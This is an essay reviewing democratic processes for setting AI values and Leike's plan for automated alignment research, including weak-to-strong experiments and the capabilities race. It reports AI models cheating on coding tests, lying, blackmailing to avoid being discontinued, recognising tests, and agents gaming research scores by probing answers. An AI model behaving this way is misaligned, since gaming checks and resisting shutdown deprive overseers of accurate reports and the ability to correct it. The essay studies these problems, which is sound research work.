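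OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that OpenAI began by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to build and test prototypes. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that over 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike supported. But in every session, a few people felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. Several teams struggled to recruit people with poor internet access, and many found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. This makes adaptability harder, since a process should respond to a change of values but not to a passing mood.

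OpenAI later compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences. Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed edits, and OpenAI decided which to adopt through an internal review. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), the company turned down proposals on custom political content and erotica because of the risks.

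OpenAI may have had good reasons for this. The participants judged single conversations, so they had no cause to think about issues such as mass political persuasion. But they didn't vote on the final edits, and the process wasn't independent of OpenAI, which could reject any answer. The study had participants from more countries than Anthropic's, though all of them had to read English. Its direct result was a revised document, and OpenAI didn't report testing how the revisions changed a model.

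Leike also suggested a chatbot that would ask people about their values in their own language and write down the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* describes something close to this. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and concerns for AI. The speed and range of languages are impressive, but Anthropic invited only people with Claude accounts, and interviews about hopes for AI don't settle what a model should do when those hopes conflict.

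The "Habermas machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps people deliberate instead of simulating them. Members of a small group write their opinions, a language model drafts statements they might all endorse, and the members rank and criticise the drafts. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, and they tended to prefer the machine's statements to those written by human mediators. The machine grew out of Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues' *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which Leike had cited as a first step towards his proposal. People keep control of the group's statement, which helps with legitimacy, but a company built the mediator, and the experiment didn't use the statements to set a chatbot's values.

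Some proposals from 2026 would take companies out of the process. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a country write the constitution for its own public model, using Denmark as an example. If people still disagree after informed debate, the constitution would record a main version and a minority version with equal standing. This avoids forcing everyone's values into one ranking, but the model still has to respond somehow, such as by presenting both views or referring the matter to a person. In simulations, the process stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the deciding committee acted in good faith. No real citizens have tried it, and a national process does not meet Leike's requirement that no single country house it.

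In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) goes further and calls for a citizens' assembly independent of AI laboratories and national governments. That would meet the requirement, but her assembly would decide how fast AI should develop, not how a model should behave.

### The documents in force

For now, companies write the documents that govern leading models. Anthropic announced Claude's current constitution in January 2026. It is 84 pages long, according to Sibarium's *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (2026). Joe Carlsmith, whose weaker definition of solving alignment came up earlier, works at Anthropic and helped write the constitution, according to his *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). OpenAI writes and revises the Model Spec. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major developers have explored democratic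 methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

Governments could regulate what AI constitutions must contain, but in the United States such a law would raise First Amendment problems, as McMullan and Frazier (2026) note in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* Government control would also replace a company's incentives with those of a single country.

### Should an AI system work out the answer?

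Leike raised the possibility that a sufficiently capable and aligned AI system might predict what an ideal process would decide, at a fraction of the cost, but he expected most people to reject the result as illegitimate. Their objection would be reasonable. Even if a pollster could predict every election perfectly, we would still want to vote, partly because voting lets us remove people who ignore us. Leike's answer was to keep talking to people from every subgroup of humanity. His 2023 proposal adds published debates and regular checks against real mini-publics. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that people still trusted a process that used AI when it also included human steps, such as a final vote. Two teams also found that taking part made people more confident in the public's ability to guide AI, an effect a simulation can't have on people who never took part.

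The system's account of human values would affect how people treat it and other AI systems, so a misaligned system would have a reason to distort that account. Checking the account against the views of real groups would help with ordinary questions, but would be least useful for questions too hard for those groups to judge. Leike suggested that each participant could eventually have an AI delegate, much smarter than the participant but closely aligned with them. This would reduce the problem of aligning AI with society to aligning one system with one person, but a flaw in the method used to align the delegates could affect all of them at once.

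Another objection is that human values aren't good enough to copy. Leike gives the example of slavery, which many people once accepted. He described his proposal as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. But his simulated groups would represent present values, so developers would have to wait for people to change their minds and then record new debates, which Leike admitted limits moral progress to human speed. The alternative is to let a person or an AI system decide which changes count as progress, and that seems riskier to me while nobody can check its reasoning. Huang and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that we should aim for principles people widely consider fair, without first settling which moral theory is true.

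*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions, though they can strengthen informal public debate. Leike largely agreed, since he wanted people involved in every important decision and meant the simulation for the many small ones. But a chatbot's default answer about abortion can look like a small decision in one conversation even though it is a large one when repeated across millions. A real mini-public should probably settle defaults like that, and a simulation could then apply the mini-public's decision to less common cases.

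## Can alignment research keep ahead of AI capabilities without a complete solution?

A developer with a fair account of people's values, but no definition of alignment and no proof, would still have to find a way to train its next model. Path A means training each new model well enough. Leike argued for this path in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), earlier in the same year that he described the complete solution. In business, a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of something that customers can use. An alignment MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones.

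### The alignment MVP

Leike argues that people can solve only a small share of all problems, and a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may or may not be one of them. An alignment MVP is a nearer target. It only has to match good human researchers, because it can work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It doesn't need access to the open internet, and it can leave out much of what it knows as long as some of what it offers is useful. In 2022 Leike's team had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so such a system would let a company turn computing power into alignment research.

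Carlsmith adds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence directly could also build the MVP, though the reverse may not be true.

Leike thought the existing training techniques of RLHF and recursive reward modelling might be enough for an MVP. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. This requirement is much weaker than the third part of his complete solution, which calls for techniques that produce fully aligned systems.

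But the method has to work again at every handover. At 99% reliability, the chance of getting through 20 independent handovers is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If reviewers catch nine in ten of the bad successors and the laboratory retrains those, the chance of getting through all 20 rises to about 98%. That figure assumes the reviewers stay reliable, but they will increasingly be AI systems from the previous generation, and a misaligned reviewer may approve a misaligned successor.

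### Is it easier to judge research than to do it?

All of this assumes that people can recognise good machine-generated alignment research. Leike thinks evaluation is often easier than generation. He finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with one, and he wonders what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like.

A commenter objected that selecting ideas that look good to a reviewer also selects ideas that fool the reviewer. In another commenter's example, 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would impress a human reviewer, but only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picks an impressive proposal at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of picking one that works. Selecting harder for impressiveness doesn't improve those odds, so something else has to steer the system towards proposals that work.

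One reply was that this kind of counting proves too much, since it applies just as well to proposals that people write. Fooling a reviewer is probably easier than doing good work if the reviewer has ten minutes, but good work may soon become easier if the review is long and well-informed critics are looking for holes. A further comment pointed out that the two cases still differ, because human proposals contain honest mistakes but nobody has selected them to look right while being wrong. The training method therefore matters, since training an AI system to imitate good researchers creates less of this selection pressure than rewarding it for a reviewer's approval.

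Leike answered that if people can't recognise good alignment proposals, human researchers are in trouble too, because they won't be able to convince anyone to adopt theirs. A sceptic replied that people are more likely to adopt bad proposals too readily. The sceptic gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption method, which may have taken only a tenth as much effort to design as it took to learn which attacks a good cipher has to withstand. Alignment researchers are arguably still learning which attacks their proposals have to withstand.

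Leike also doubted that unaided people would reject every bad proposal. He was more optimistic about reviewers with AI assistants that point out flaws. These reviewers would have to reject every disastrous proposal, but they could also turn down many good ones because the system can always produce more.

### Measuring alignment

By January 2026 Leike was relying less on people's ability to judge ideas and more on measurement. Much of his optimism rested on automated auditing, which uses tests run by AI. In *Alignment is not solved*, he describes it as the best overall measure available, though a very imperfect one. Each audit starts from a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web.

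Leike became nervous in early 2025, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of that period would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Audit results then improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. Simple fixes were very effective. To reduce blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic added some examples of good conduct, training scenarios and synthetic data for the reward model, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero.

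A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated. After Anthropic removed the dataset, the final model was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that test awareness had some effect, but that it was minor compared with the overall progress.

Leike still calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that nobody has yet seen how current methods fare with systems smarter than humans. Leike also admits there has been little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which experts may disagree. His team spent much of 2025 on them and doesn't really know why its techniques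 failed to help.

Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, so this looks like a serious problem for an automated researcher. Leike's way round it is to find parts of the research that people can score. One such score is performance gap recovered (PGR). A weak model labels some training examples, and a stronger model, the student, learns from those labels. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a system smarter than themselves. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct labels instead. Then:

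PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 missing points, for a PGR of 0.23. At 79.4% its PGR would be 0.97. Calculating PGR requires the correct answers, so researchers can't use it directly on problems that nobody can solve yet.

### Two experiments with automated researchers

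In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents try to raise PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

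One of the agents' leading methods prompts the untrained strong model several times to judge between two answers, varying the wording and the order of the answers. It uses these judgments to estimate which of the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong, and trains the strong model on corrected labels. It then repeats the correction with the trained model's judgments, which should be better. On the small models this gave a PGR of 0.78. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be noise. The larger model's raw preferences were too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences in the wrong way, but the result is still a reason not to assume that methods from small models will transfer to larger ones.

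The agents also gamed the score. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could find the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, they ran the code instead of learning from the weak model. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment, which suggests that agents can game a score much as they can fool a reviewer.

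In the second experiment, from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten alignment failures to reduce in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The failures included deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, the agents tried to close the gap between the model's scores on several tests and perfect scores. The combined score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another got zero. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents never saw and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

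Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. Their result was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. The comparison shows that the agents can try many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model costs against the $150 an hour the researchers received, but not that their ideas are better than people's.

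All ten winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The methods still passed the experiment's safeguard because it rejected only drops too large to be noise. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

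In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This is probably the closest published experiment to a handover on path A. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's audit score to 65%, an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. However, the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

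### Errors that nobody notices

Both experiments used problems whose solutions could be scored. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are more worried about the rest of alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, they argue that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the AI agents doing it is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

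Somebody eventually has to combine many results into an overall judgement of whether the next model is safe. Suppose ten papers all conclude that it is, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that it's false and would make all ten wrong, the chance is at least one in ten. An overall judgement that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if each paper's uncertainty was reported carefully and honestly.

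Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model have the same weights and training, and training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes people tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" when the model under test can see the name. Unlike a bad result in physics, which later experiments usually expose, an error in alignment research may come to light only after the developer has deployed the model.

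Leike would presumably reply, as he does in January, that people will be able to follow what a human-level automated researcher does because alignment research is their own field. He also suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting findings many times. Replication protects against chance results, but not against an assumption that every copy shares. Using models from several developers, along with human critics, should reduce the number of shared assumptions, though models trained on much of the same text would still share some blind spots.

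Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research, which helps show where this objection matters most. In "number-go-up" research, such as raising PGR, the main question is whether a score improved. In what he calls normal science, researchers can test a claim by experiment or check it by proof. In conceptual research, experiments and proofs don't help much, so people have to rely on thinking about the claim, as they do in philosophy. The categories depend on how people can check a result. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it wasn't conceptual research by this definition because physicists could test its predictions.

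Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Automated researchers could then do a huge amount of experimental work on ways to evaluate the conceptual part. Starting with the experimental work seems right, but it may still leave a gap, because people can often confirm a flaw that an AI system points out, but it's much harder to confirm that the system is right when it reports none. Deciding whether a formal definition captures what people mean by alignment is also conceptual research, so path A could improve training for years without getting much closer to Leike's theory.

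### The race

Leike saw from the beginning that a system able to do alignment research might speed up AI capabilities even more, because much of the daily work is the same. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and that its estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies'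 models.

Outsiders can't easily check the exact figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and the estimate is about capabilities, so we can't infer from it whether alignment research sped up by as much.

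The part of alignment research that AI can't speed up will limit the pace of the whole. If human judgement takes half of researchers' time, even instant coding and experiments would only double their pace. If it takes 5%, they could go at most 20 times faster. Leike says decisions based on research taste take only a very small fraction of his team's time, which is good news for path A. But that fraction will grow as agents take over everything else, and people will have far more results to check. Chen and colleagues add that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback comes more easily.

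In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger wrote that, despite its best efforts, Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to solve it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His assessment is compatible with Leike's view that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", because Leike proposes building a trustworthy AI researcher that can find the plan Hubinger says is missing. Whether that counts as being on track depends on how soon that researcher can be built and how much time it then has.

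Several AI leaders began to ask for more time. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", almost exactly what path A requires. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

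In 2022 Leike expected slowing down to be "prohibitively difficult", and these statements don't yet prove him wrong. Two weeks before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had started training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. Each company fears that if it stops alone, a less careful competitor will take the lead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, therefore favours binding rules for all companies as well as voluntary steps.

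A slowdown would also be more useful with an alignment MVP than without one. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as people, they could do five years' worth of human research during a six-month delay, though people would have only six months to check it.
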